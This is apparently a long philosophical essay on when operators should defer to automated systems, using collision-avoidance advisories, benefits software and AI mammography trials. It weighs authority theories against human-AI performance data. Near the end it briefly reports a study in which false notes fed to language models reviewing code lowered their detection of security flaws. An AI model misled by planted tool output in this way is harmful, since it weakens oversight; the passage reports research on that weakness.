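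Both replies seem right but incomplete, and they explain why the pilot's position differs from the client's. A pilot is not free to stop caring about collisions, and nobody thinks it important that she avoid them in her own way. But Darwall is right that superior knowledge doesn't fully explain why she must follow an advisory. If she ignores one, she wrongs her passengers and the other crew, and has to explain herself to her airline and the regulator. Her obligations are to these people, not to TCAS, so an account of why she must follow it has to mention some of them.

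### Whether exclusion is only great weight

Other critics think the notion of an exclusionary reason is an unnecessary complication. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Scott Shapiro and Allen Buchanan among those who treat an authority's directive as an especially strong reason to be weighed with all the others. On this view, the pilot follows the advisory because the reasons for doing so are very strong, and the controller's instruction is too weak a reason to outweigh them.

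Moore raises a related doubt about whether expert advice gives people exclusionary reasons. He argues that a forecast of rain, like the doctor's advice to take a drug, is only a reason to believe something, and it excludes none of people's reasons for having a picnic. Raz had listed expert advice among his examples of exclusionary reasons, though Moore reports that he apparently changed his mind later. Moore also explains without exclusionary reasons why people often stick to a decision they have already made. Deciding again may take more effort than any improvement would be worth. Much of what operators do could have the same explanation. For example, an officer who accepts grants without reading them may only think that reading them is a poor use of her time.

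Raz's defenders can point out that weight and exclusion produce different patterns of behaviour. A very heavy reason outweighs small reasons of every kind, but a large enough reason of any kind can outweigh it. As Placani explains, an exclusionary reason defeats even the weightiest reasons within its scope but does not exclude even trifling ones outside it. The aviation rule follows the exclusionary pattern. An advisory overrides even the most urgent instruction from a controller, but a stall warning is outside the rule's scope and takes priority over the advisory.

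Raz also argued against weighing, in a passage Quigley quotes. Suppose a person tries to allow for her own fallibility by treating the authority's reasons as 20% stronger than they seem to her. She will follow the authority more often and make fewer mistakes when she does. But where she still disagrees, her rate of mistakes will be as high as before, and higher than the authority's.

Suppose an officer disagrees with a system about 100 yes-or-no cases, and the system is right in 70 of them. If she always follows it, she will be right 70 times. Now suppose she overrules it in the 20 cases where she feels surest. If feeling sure has nothing to do with being right, she will be right in 6 of those cases, where the system would have been right in 14, and her total will fall to 62. But if she feels sure because she has noticed something, and is right in 15 of the 20, her total will rise to 80.

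Quigley objects that Raz assumes the person has no other relevant information, while in real disagreements people often do. Raz's argument is therefore sound only for officers whose confidence doesn't indicate whether they are right. An office could find out which of its officers this describes by keeping records of their overrides.

### Errors that an outsider can see

Quigley argues the point further with cases where non-experts can see that an authority has gone wrong. In one, a government divides its territory into districts during a pandemic and restricts travel between them. A district boundary separates a man from someone he loves, who lives a few streets away, is ill and cannot get proper care. He accepts the policy and knows no epidemiology, but he knows something about this journey that the officials who drew the boundary could not have considered. Quigley calls this accidental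 expertise and thinks the man should go.

His other main case is a real one from early 2020, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised the general public against wearing masks, apparently because it feared that medical staff would run short of them. An ordinary reader could see that if masks were worth saving for hospitals, they probably had some use elsewhere. Zeynep Tufekci, an academic without medical credentials, made this argument in the New York Times in March, and the CDC changed its position in April.

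Raz's treatment of the pharmacologist does not cover these people, because their knowledge is not a field that anyone could define in advance. If the man must decide whether the travel rule has authority over this journey, he has to weigh the journey's merits, which the rule was supposed to spare him from doing. So Quigley thinks an authority cannot be piecemeal, exclusionary and knowable at once. Raz makes an exception for mistakes so clear that nobody needs to deliberate about them. Quigley replies that many mistakes are not obvious but are suspicious enough to be worth a closer look.

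Quigley would give up exclusion and keep the rest. He thinks people should train themselves to follow good authorities from habit, without deliberating, while staying alert to warning signs that interrupt the habit and make them think. A driver on a familiar route does something like this. A defender of Raz can answer that people who are biased about a decision will also be biased about whether it looks suspicious. Quigley replies that Raz relies on people's judgement of where their own expertise lies, and the same bias would affect that judgement. He suggests that people allow for bias by requiring more confidence before they disobey, perhaps 75% instead of 51%.

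For the benefits officer, Quigley's proposal seems better than Raz's. She can accept grants from habit and stop when a payslip has somebody else's name on it. Nobody can list every such oddity in advance, and stopping takes only a few minutes. For the pilot, his proposal seems worse. Seeing another aircraft is just the kind of sign that would make her stop and think, but EASA warns crews not to act on it. The other crew is also relying on her not to stop and think. Quigley himself treats emergencies that leave little time to think as standard cases for deference.

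The two proposals are closer in practice than in theory, because a pilot's response to an advisory is also a trained habit with a short list of warning signs, such as the stall warning. They still differ on who should choose the signs. Aviation regulators and airlines choose them beforehand, which makes sense when pilots have only seconds to respond and other people depend on the response. An officer with time to read can be left to notice warning signs for herself.

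Placani also raises three objections to the knowability condition. First, a person who finds that she does better by following an authority may be justified only in acting as if it were legitimate, which does not show that it is. Second, a person may be unable to compare the value of deciding well with the value of deciding for herself, and so cannot tell whether the independence condition holds. Third, what reason requires can be too vague for anyone to tell whether an authority improves matters.

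A Razian can answer the first point by denying that there is a gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes this reply to a similar objection from Darwall. On Raz's account, having a duty simply is having a reason of the right kind, so someone who has that reason is not merely acting as if she had the duty. The other two points depend on the case. In Placani's own example, the board of a yacht club bans inflatable water toys from the marina, and a member who doesn't care about water toys loses nothing by letting the board decide. Everyone agrees that aircraft should not collide, and investigators can tell whether they have, but it is much harder to say what would count as a better prison sentence. If nobody can establish that a sentencing program helps judges comply with the reasons that apply to them, the Razian should accept that the program has no authority over them, which limits the theory's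 scope but does not refute it.

### Whether a machine can be the authority

TCAS may lack authority over pilots even if they ought to follow it. On David Enoch's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, someone who exercises authority intends to give another person a reason, communicates that intention, and intends the reason to depend on the other person recognising that intention. A collision-avoidance system has no intentions, so it cannot exercise authority in this sense. Raz's dependence thesis is less demanding, but it still requires an authority to base its directives on the reasons that apply to the people under it.

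One could read that requirement generously and count it as met if the output depends on the right facts. TCAS might then meet it, since it calculates from the positions and movements of the aircraft, which the pilot cares about too. A benefits program that had learned from past decisions might not meet it if it refused claims from certain streets because earlier officers used to. Its output would then depend on something irrelevant to whether anyone qualifies, even if the program was often right.

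Depending on the right facts may still not be enough. Thomas Christiano adapts an example in which the Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. George accepts because he would be worse at it than anyone else they could appoint. Following their orders incompetently slows production, so he complies best with his own reasons by doing as they direct. The normal justification thesis then seems to give the Nazis authority over him, which is absurd. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Adams's solution is that an authority must also be trustworthy and recognise the responsibility that comes with changing what other people have to do. The Nazis fail this test, and so does TCAS, however reliable it is, because it cannot recognise a responsibility.

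A simpler answer is that the authority is the institution behind the machine. The European regulation describes TCAS as providing advice, but the regulation itself obliges pilots to follow that advice. As with the manager's instruction to officers, the duty would carry over to any system that regulators approved instead. Without the rule, a pilot would have no legal duty to climb when TCAS advised it, but she would still have strong reason to, because the other crew might be descending. This answer also meets Darwall's objection, since a regulator can demand compliance and hold pilots to account.

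Before an institution tells people to follow an authority, though, it needs evidence that they will do better by following it. A regulator cannot weigh the reasons in each encounter, but it can establish beforehand that crews who follow advisories collide less often than crews who don't. If a benefits manager buys a program without testing it and tells officers to follow it, nobody has established that they will decide claims more accurately by doing so. The manager can't defend the instruction by comparing the program to the arbitrator, either. The arbitrator has already deducted for the delay, so the customer may not deduct for it again. But if the program never took account of the claimant's second payslip, an officer who considers it is counting it for the first time.

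In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar considers these systems from the position of the people they are used on. He uses the term "automatic authorities" for computer systems that some people use to exercise power over others, by determining what they may know, what they may have and what options are open to them. Lazar argues that good results alone do not justify such power, and that it also matters who exercises it and by what procedure. Raz's theory is about whether the officer decides better by following the program, whereas Lazar is concerned with the claimant, who never chose the program and may not know it exists. Even if the program improved every officer's decisions, she could still ask who had decided her claim and what entitled them to decide it that way.

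## Replacing one's own judgement or adding to it

Raz's theory is mainly about what people should do. An officer who enters "refuse" because a rule requires it can comply fully while thinking that the claimant qualifies. Philosophers give two main answers to the separate question of what she should believe once she has seen the output. According to epistemic pre-emption, the output replaces her own reasons for thinking the claimant eligible or ineligible. According to the total evidence view, she weighs the output together with those reasons, though it may count for much more.

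### From action to belief

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, summarises how she extended Raz's theory from action to belief. Her pre-emption thesis holds that when an authority believes something, that is a reason for me to believe it, and this reason replaces my other reasons on the question rather than adding to them. Her version of the normal justification thesis holds that I am justified in treating someone's belief as authoritative if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth and avoid error by believing what they believe than by working it out myself. In a second version, the test is whether the belief is more likely to survive my later reflection.

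As in Raz's theory, a person may still think about the replaced reasons, but she does not weigh them against the authority's word (Lackey, *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, 2018).

The main support for pre-emption is the track-record argument, Raz's argument against weighing, applied to beliefs. For an operator, it runs as follows.

1. On some range of questions, the system is right more often than the operator, and she knows this.
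2. She has no other information about which of its answers are wrong.
3. If she weighs its answers against her own, she will still reject some of them.
4. Where she accepts its answer, she will be wrong as often as it is. Where she rejects it, she will be wrong as often as she was before, which is more often than the system.
5. So she will be right more often if she always adopts its answer.
6. Her aim is to believe what is true and avoid believing what is false.
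7. So she should let its answer replace her own.

Zagzebski also cites experiments, described by Lackey, in which people and rats predict whether a red or green light will flash. If green flashes 75% of the time, rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green on about 75% of trials, and if they pick those trials at random, they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

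Lackey rejects pre-emption but sees the appeal of the argument for it. She imagines knowing that she is bad at recognising sexist remarks and that a colleague is good at it. If she weighed the colleague's opinion against her own, she might wrongly favour her own, and the prejudice behind her poor judgement might also distort the weighing.

### Counting a disagreement

The third premise is weaker than it looks. Suppose a question has two answers, A and B, that are equally likely beforehand. The system is right 90% of the time and the operator 70%. Their errors are independent, so she is no more likely to be wrong when the system is wrong. In 100 cases, we should expect the following:

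| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator agrees with the system | 63 | 3 | 66 |
| Operator disagrees with the system | 27 | 7 | 34 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If the system returns A and the operator thinks B, A is still correct in 27 cases out of 34, or 79%. This is because the system's answer is nine times as likely if A is true as if B is (90% divided by 10%), while the operator's opinion is only 7/3 times as likely if B is true as if A is (70% divided by 30%). Dividing nine by 7/3 gives odds of 27 to 7 for A.

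An operator who weighs the two correctly will therefore choose A every time, as pre-emption recommends, and be right in 90 cases. She weighs the system's answers without rejecting any, so the third premise does not hold for her. She would be right less often only if she gave her own opinion more weight than its accuracy justifies.

However, her confidence would differ. An operator who replaces her own answer with the system's is 90% sure every time. One who weighs both answers is about 95% sure when they agree (63 in 66) and 79% sure of the system's answer when they don't. The difference matters when an action requires a certain level of confidence. A surgeon who will operate only if she is at least 85% sure would go ahead on the system's answer alone, but would order another test if she also took her own disagreement into account.

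Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, uses the possibility of suspending judgement to attack the step from the fifth premise to the conclusion. Raz's example was a choice between selling shares and keeping them, where putting off the decision amounts to keeping them. With beliefs, suspending judgement is a third option. In the table, an operator who suspended judgement whenever she disagreed with the system would avoid 7 false beliefs and miss 27 true ones. That is an improvement only if a false belief is at least about four times as bad as a true one is good (27 divided by 7).

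Zagzebski replies that an authority can also suspend judgement, and that a person who defers to it should then suspend judgement too. She grants that someone who hates falsehood more than they love truth may reasonably suspend judgement more often. The first reply does not address part of Keren's point, because the system has no information about what this operator thinks. The operator's disagreement is new evidence that distinguishes the cases where the system is 79% likely to be right from those where it is 95% likely.

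Keren also argues that I am not justified in believing a source just because it is more reliable than I am. In his example, Al knows that he is very likely to be wrong about something and that Sue, a second-year student, is only slightly less likely to be wrong. He would not be justified in believing what she tells him. But it can be reasonable to act on an answer without being justified in believing it. An officer who must decide a claim by five o'clock, and who would be right 52% of the time on her own, has reason to follow a system that is right 55% of the time, but neither figure justifies her in being convinced of the answer.

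These figures hold only if the operator's errors are independent of the system's, which may be unrealistic if both look at the same scan. Suppose instead that she is wrong in all 10 cases that the system gets wrong and in 20 others. She is still right 70% of the time, but they now disagree in only 20 cases, and the system is right in all of them. They agree in 80 cases and are right in 70 of those, or 87.5%. Her agreement should make her slightly less sure than the system's 90% record would, and her disagreement should make her certain that the system is right. To weigh her own opinion properly, an operator needs to know how far her mistakes overlap with the system's, and few operators have any way to find out.

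### Broken legs

With the original figures, the operator's opinion cannot reverse the choice, but other evidence can. The system's answer favours A by nine to one, so evidence that is more than nine times as likely under B as under A makes B the better choice. The evidence must also be independent of what the system has already used.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of when to override a formula in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight from facts such as his age and habits. Suppose it gives a 90% probability that he will go, and somebody then learns that he has just broken his leg. If a broken leg is 100 times as likely for a man who stays at home as for one who goes out, the odds become 100 to 9 that he stays at home, and it would be silly to stick with the formula.

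Operators may be too ready to think they have found a broken leg. Meehl returned to the example in *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957) and pointed out that anyone can verify a broken leg and that its effect on walking is not in doubt. Few of a clinician's hunches about a patient are like that. An operator may suspect dishonest claimants only slightly more often than honest ones, a ratio far short of nine to one.

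The threshold depends on the base rate as well as the system's accuracy, so it is not always nine. In the benefits office, 912 of the 916 grants are right, so the odds that a granted claim is eligible are 228 to 1. An officer should reverse a grant only if she finds something more than 228 times as likely in an ineligible claim as in an eligible one. A second payslip that the claimant did not declare might be strong enough evidence, but a vague answer on the form would not. A refused claim is still more likely to be eligible than not, at odds of 4 to 3, so she needs no further evidence to doubt a refusal.

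### More data or better reasoning

Philosophers describe complete deference with the idea of an expert function. The operator treats the system as an expert function for a question if, on learning only that it gives an answer a probability of, say, 70%, she gives that answer 70% too. The word "only" matters because she may also have evidence that the system lacks, as in the broken leg case, and then its probability need not be right for her.

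Ned Hall, in *Two Mistakes about Credence and Chance* (2004), distinguishes two reasons for treating someone as an expert. A database expert has more information than I do. If she knows everything I know, my evidence adds nothing to her opinion and I can adopt it. An analyst expert is better than I am at judging what a body of evidence supports, but she may not have all of my evidence. I should then adopt the opinion she would hold if she had it. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls such an adviser a guru and says I should believe what I expect she would believe given my extra evidence.

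Software that assesses benefits claims can be both kinds of expert. It may have a claimant's payment history, which the officer cannot see, and it may combine 30 facts about a claim more consistently than she can. If she has also seen a letter that nobody scanned, she should ask what the program would recommend if it had the letter's contents. Sometimes she can find out by entering the missing fact. If the program has no field for it, she has to estimate the effect herself, and she may be bad at that.

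The best defence of pre-emption applies when an expert reasons better than a layperson from evidence they share. Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, argue that an authority's belief gives a layperson an undercutting defeater. This is evidence that her grounds do not really support her conclusion, whereas a rebutting defeater is evidence that the conclusion is false. If I learn that a wall which looks red is under a red lamp, its appearance no longer supports the conclusion that it is red. A layperson who learns what an authority believes usually has reason to think that the authority has already evaluated her evidence better than she has, so she should stop relying on it directly.

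This explains why the officer's own reasoning can lose its weight, which is only asserted in the track-record argument. Suppose she thinks a self-employed claimant earns too much, because she has read his turnover as if it were profit. The program has processed the same accounts and returns "grant". Her reading of the accounts now counts for little, since the program's answer suggests she has misread them. But the explanation does not cover the letter that nobody scanned, because the program never evaluated it. Constantin and Grundmann describe their thesis as a limited version of pre-emption. Hexsel partly defends the same argument in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, allowing people to disagree rationally with an authority in a limited range of cases.

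### Reasons on the same side, and outrageous answers

Pre-emption also requires people to set aside reasons that support the authority's answer, which is harder to defend. If I already believe something for a good reason, and an authority then tells me the same thing, I have to stop basing my belief on that reason. My belief then seems less well supported than it could have been. Lange associates this objection with Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy, among others.

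In the table, an operator who agrees with the system can be 95% sure, but she loses five percentage points of justified confidence if she ignores her own opinion. She also loses a backup if the system turns out to be wrong. If the vendor announces that last month's outputs were faulty, an officer who had read the payslips still has grounds for her decision, while one who relied only on the output has none. Raz avoided this problem in the case of action by saying that a directive excludes only the reasons that conflict with it, so people may refrain from killing both because the law forbids it and because killing is wrong.

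A defender of pre-emption can answer that someone who keeps both her own reason and the authority's is double counting, since the authority has probably relied on hers already. That is true to the extent that the evidence overlaps. In the example with shared errors, the operator's agreement gave the answer no support and even counted slightly against it. But if she reached the same answer from a different source, such as a telephone call to the claimant's employer, she has two reasons and may count both.

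Keren defends pre-emption by looking at how people criticise one another. If we think a layperson should believe climate scientists on their authority, we cannot also blame her for not weighing all the evidence herself. He also connects pre-emption with trust, which he thinks gives people a reason not to take certain precautions. Someone who insists on weighing all the evidence does not trust her informant, just as parents who fill the house with cameras do not trust the babysitter.

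In *The Trust Argument for Preemptionism*, Jäger rejects this kind of argument, whose defenders claim that trusting an authority means lowering one's guard, and so not using one's own reasons even as a backup. He would prefer authorities to help people weigh their own considerations and so understand the question better. The blame also seems to have another possible explanation. A layperson who rejects climate science keeps a belief that she has strong evidence against, and a defender of total evidence can criticise her for that. A parent can also trust the babysitter and still notice that the kitchen is full of smoke.

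Lackey's own objections concern authorities that have gone badly wrong. Someone raised among white supremacists could conscientiously judge that believing what her community believes will best survive her reflection, because the community has shaped how she reflects. On Zagzebski's theory, her beliefs would then seem to be rational. In Lackey's second case, a pastor tells someone who regards him as a moral authority that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her evidence, it is rational for her to believe him. Lackey concludes that people should treat experts as advisers, whose testimony is evidence to weigh. *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* adds the problem of experts who prey on those who defer to them.

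*Preemptive Authority* replies that outrage alone is no reason to reject an expert judgement, because some outrageous judgements are true. This is a fair warning, since laypeople have often found true scientific claims absurd. The paper also argues that pre-emption still allows people to reject some outrageous judgements. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) likewise defends a version of the authority view against Lackey.

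The total evidence view seems to explain better than pre-emption why people should be more doubtful of an outrageous answer. Suppose an answer had odds of 1 to 1,000 before the system returned it, and the system is right 90% of the time whichever answer is true. The odds are now 9 to 1,000, so the answer is still less than 1% likely, but a person who replaced her own reasons with the system's answer would be 90% sure of it. A defender of pre-emption can say that the system is an authority only on less surprising questions, but someone has to use background knowledge to tell which questions those are.

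### Whether a machine can be an epistemic authority

Zagzebski allows that objects can be authorities, and gives satellite navigation as an example. She argues that someone who knows the way better than I do meets the justification condition before telling me anything. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, objects that believing something is not a way of exercising authority. If I copy my neighbour's gardening because she knows more than I do, I am not obeying her, since she has not told me to do anything. Zagzebski largely accepts this, and says that a navigation system's authority is weaker than a person's.

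The philosopher Rico Hauswald has argued that some AI systems should count as artificial epistemic authorities. According to Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Hauswald starts from the things people actually defer to, including some that have no beliefs and cannot testify, and defines authority so that such things can have it. Bell thinks that redefining the terms does little to help us decide when to rely on AI. He proposes reasoning about a system as if it were a human witness, as far as the similarities allow, without claiming that it is one.

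*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems cannot be experts, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that they lack, however accurate their predictions are. A person who uses a system properly can form a hybrid with it that can be both an expert and an authority. In radiology, for example, the proper object of trust is then the radiologist working with the program rather than the program itself.

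A 90% accurate program that understands nothing is still much more likely to be right than an operator who is right 70% of the time, because the comparison depends only on error rates. Understanding matters more for exceptions. A doctor who knows why a formula works can recognise that a broken leg makes it useless in a particular case, whereas a formula with no field for injuries returns the same number as before.

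Operators do not necessarily need to see how a system works. Durán and Jongsma argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) that medical AI can deserve trust because it is reliable, even if nobody can follow its computations. A history of successful use, for example, can be a reason to trust its results, as it is for many familiar instruments. They add that reliability alone does not justify a doctor in acting on a result, because ethical questions about the treatment remain. But an officer who cannot see which facts the program used may be unable to tell whether the letter in her hand contains new evidence or facts it already used.

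### Lange's default of deferring

Lange accepts that some AI systems could be authorities but thinks that the objections to pre-emption are stronger for them than for people. Users may assume that such an accurate system has already considered their reasons when it has not. A human expert may hesitate or contradict herself, while a program can give a wrong answer with no sign of doubt. He therefore proposes that users treat a system's output as one contributory reason among others. In practice, the user should withhold or reconsider deference if any of four conditions holds:

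- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring error;
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

If none of them holds, the user defers.

That last step makes the proposal look much less like a rival to pre-emption. When none of the conditions holds, an officer adopts the program's answer, even if she would have read the accounts differently. Her own reading is not an independent reason, since the program has considered the same accounts, so it has no effect on what she concludes. Constantin and Grundmann would recommend the same. Careful defenders of pre-emption also accept exceptions, and Lange's first two conditions describe ways a system can fail to be an authority on the question.

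An example of the third condition is when two independent systems, each right 90% of the time, give opposite answers. The answers cancel out, so an operator whose own judgement is right 70% of the time has a 70% chance of being right if she follows it. Previously, her judgement could not affect the choice.

The fourth is the broken-leg condition, but it applies to weak evidence as well as strong. Suppose the operator notices something the system missed, and it is three times as likely under B as under A. The system's answer is still 75% likely (odds of 9 to 3), so she should accept it. Lange can say that she only has to reconsider, perhaps by giving the system the new fact and asking again. But the condition doesn't specify how strong a new reason must be to change her answer, as a total evidence view should, so his rule is better described as pre-emption with a requirement to reconsider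 when new evidence appears.

The two proposals differ more in how much attention they demand. If the output replaces an operator's own reasons, she can stop gathering them. Under Lange's rule, she must know enough about the case to notice new evidence, which usually means at least opening the file. He regards this as an advantage, because it keeps experts in practice and gives human oversight a purpose. That seems right for an operator who does look at the file, but one who defers in 95 cases out of 100 gets little practice at deciding and may not recognise a fact that would have mattered. Lange also admits that few current systems would easily meet his requirements for an authority, so in many cases the default would not yet apply.

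### How well people combine the two

An operator who weighed everything correctly would never expect to do worse than the system alone. Experiments suggest that real operators often do.

Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 180 radiologists to assess past chest X-ray cases. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI program's probabilities for each condition and, separately, whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the program did not use. The program alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, while seeing the clinical history did. Confident predictions improved diagnoses, and uncertain ones made them worse.

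Agarwal and colleagues compared these answers with those of an ideal reasoner and found two errors. The radiologists gave the program too little weight relative to their own opinion. They also treated its prediction as independent of theirs, although both came from the same image, and so made the mistake described above of counting shared evidence twice. The clinical history shows that the radiologists had something to add, but they did not add it efficiently. The researchers concluded that, unless someone could correct these errors, it was usually best to give a case either to a radiologist or to the program, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the program.

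Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for the same pattern in a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. An experiment that compares assisted people only with unassisted people can therefore show a benefit even when the AI alone would have done better.

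The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations where people outperformed the AI, but adding a person made the results worse by 0.54 where the AI outperformed people. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task also recognise bad advice about it, while those who most need the advice are least able to judge it. On average, the combinations made results worse in tasks that required a decision and did better in tasks that required creating something, such as text or images, though few of the experiments involved creating something. The experiments predate today's systems, but greater accuracy does not remove the difficulty, because a more accurate system leaves fewer cases in which a person's disagreement improves the result.

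The total evidence view concerns how people should weigh evidence, not how well they do it, so these findings do not refute it, but they do affect what an office should tell its officers. If officers regularly overrate their own opinions, telling them to weigh everything may produce worse decisions than telling them to follow the system except in specified circumstances, even if those exceptions sometimes omit a good reason to depart from it. The office would need its own figures to know which instruction works better, since its officers may be better than the system on some kinds of claim.

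In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested a way of dividing work between people and AI, using an online experiment in which people checked whether statements were true. Participants again gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own accuracy rather than underrated the AI's. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and to give people the uncertain ones along with its prediction. Nearly all the benefit came from automating the confident cases, and very little from showing people the predictions for the rest.

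## When a second look is worth its cost

A merits check takes time, and it can introduce an error as well as correct one. With a few estimates, an office can work out which recommendations its officers should re-check and which they should follow.

### A rule for one recommendation

Let q be the chance that a recommendation is wrong. If it is wrong, a check corrects it with probability d and avoids a loss L, so on average this benefit is worth q·d·L. If the recommendation is right, the check overturns it by mistake with probability f and causes a loss M, so the average harm is (1 − q)·f·M. If the check itself costs c, it pays when

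q·d·L − (1 − q)·f·M > c

Rearranging this gives the break-even value of q, above which checking pays:

q = (c + f·M) / (d·L + f·M)

Suppose that reading a file in the benefits office costs €40 of an officer's time, corrects 60% of wrong recommendations and overturns 3% of right ones, and that wrongly granting or refusing a claim does €5,000 of harm. Reading the file then breaks even when q is 190/3,150, or about 6%. The system's refusals are wrong 57% of the time, far above that figure, but its grants are wrong only 0.4% of the time.

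Checking a refusal therefore gains about €1,610. This is the average value of the corrections, €1,714, minus €64 for mistaken reversals and €40 for the reading. Checking a grant loses about €176, because the corrections are worth only €13, while mistaken reversals do €149 of harm and the reading costs €40. The officer should check refusals and accept grants without checking. The table shows what three policies would cost over the 1,000 claims.

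| Policy | Wrong refusals | Wrong grants | Cost of reading | Total cost, including harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every output | 48 | 4 | €0 | €260,000 |
| Read only the refusals | 19 | 5 | €3,360 | about €125,000 |
| Read every file | 47 | 3 | €40,000 | about €286,000 |

Reading every file is the most expensive policy, partly because of the officers' time and partly because they overturn some correct grants. An officer who wrongly overturns 3% of the 912 correct grants turns away about 27 people who qualify, while catching two or three who don't. Even an officer who never made a mistake should leave the grants alone, because reading one would save €22 on average and cost €40. Refusals are worth reading almost regardless of the officer's skill, because the savings cover the cost as long as she corrects at least 4% of the wrong ones.

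Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used similar reasoning to propose an expected-value criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It requires the rates at which each misses failures and raises false alarms, the losses from wrong decisions and gains from right ones, and the probability of a failure. Their criterion is for choosing between a person and a machine, whereas the checking rule is for deciding whether to add a person's work to the machine's. An office therefore needs to know how often its officers correct a wrong refusal, which it cannot infer from how well they decide claims on their own.

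### When one error does more harm than the other

A wrongful refusal may cause someone to lose their home, while a wrongful grant usually costs the taxpayer money that the office can try to recover. If the harm of a wrongful refusal is €20,000 and that of a wrongful grant is still €5,000, then L, the loss that a check can avoid, is €20,000 when the system returns "refuse". The gain from checking rises to about €6,750, and the break-even q falls to 1.6%.

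When the system recommends "grant", M is the greater harm, because a mistaken reversal would wrongly refuse a claim. The loss from checking a grant rises from €176 to about €624, and the break-even q rises to 18%. Higher stakes for claimants are therefore a reason to check more refusals and fewer grants, although a manager might well respond by ordering more checks of both.

Refusals were already well worth checking, so the more serious harm does not change what the officer should do here. It would matter if the system improved until only 3% of its refusals were wrong. Checking a refusal would then lose about €95 if the harms were equal, but gain about €175 with the more serious harm. Two offices with the same software and error rates can therefore be right to have different rules if the harms differ.

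### Fewer readings of mammograms

The MASAI trial, a large study of breast screening in Sweden, tested whether it is safe to drop some second looks. It compared standard double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram, with an arrangement in which an AI program first scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

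Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews successive analyses of a screening trial with nearly 106,000 women and reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. It also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Giving every woman one reading instead of two would have reduced the workload by 50%, so screening with AI eliminated most of the second readings.

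The trial also looked for cancers that screening had missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, and the data are compatible with a rate up to 18% higher in the AI group, just within the 20% limit the researchers had set beforehand. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% with standard reading. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

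This is good evidence for concentrating second looks where errors are most likely. The radiologists also had the program's help in reading the images, however, so it does not show that the selection of cases caused the improvement. It also does not support deferring to the program completely, because at least one radiologist still read every examination. Sánchez adds that none of the analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

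### Errors that a second look repeats

An office could easily overestimate d by testing its officers on errors that are easy to find. In the rule, d measures their success at finding the errors the system actually makes, and the cases the system gets wrong may also be difficult for people.

Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, studied 119 interval cancers from a Swiss screening programme. Radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms and saw no abnormality in 82. Another radiologist viewing the same images would have had little chance of finding those cancers, so d was close to zero however many people looked. A different kind of test might have found some of them.

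The same problem arises when an officer and a program both misread a set of accounts. With 57% of refusals wrong, checking is worth its cost even if d is low. But in the version of the office where 400 of the 1,000 claimants were ineligible, fewer than 8% of refusals were wrong, and checking one gained only about €52 with equal harms. Reading the files in that office would no longer be worth its cost if d fell from 60% to below 46%. Telephoning the employer might then be better, even if it took longer.

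Seeing the recommendation first can also lower d. An officer who sees "refuse" before she opens the file may read it looking for grounds to refuse. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score passed a set threshold, the case went to a joint conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. Their readings were therefore independent of the AI, but each examination still took two radiologists, whereas MASAI's arrangement saved most of the second readings.

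An office might try to check recommendations with almost no effort by giving the job to a second program. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested language models in this role. The models looked for security flaws in computer code using notes from a tool that analyses code without running it, and the researchers deliberately made some of the notes false. False assurances that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, and often raised it because the model looked for the check and found it.

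If benefits software behaved the same way, a second program would be worst at correcting wrongly granted claims, because granting a claim also implies that nothing is wrong with it. Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Having a model verify each note in a separate step recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model, but another gained less, and that gain could have been due to chance.

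### Overruling the right cases

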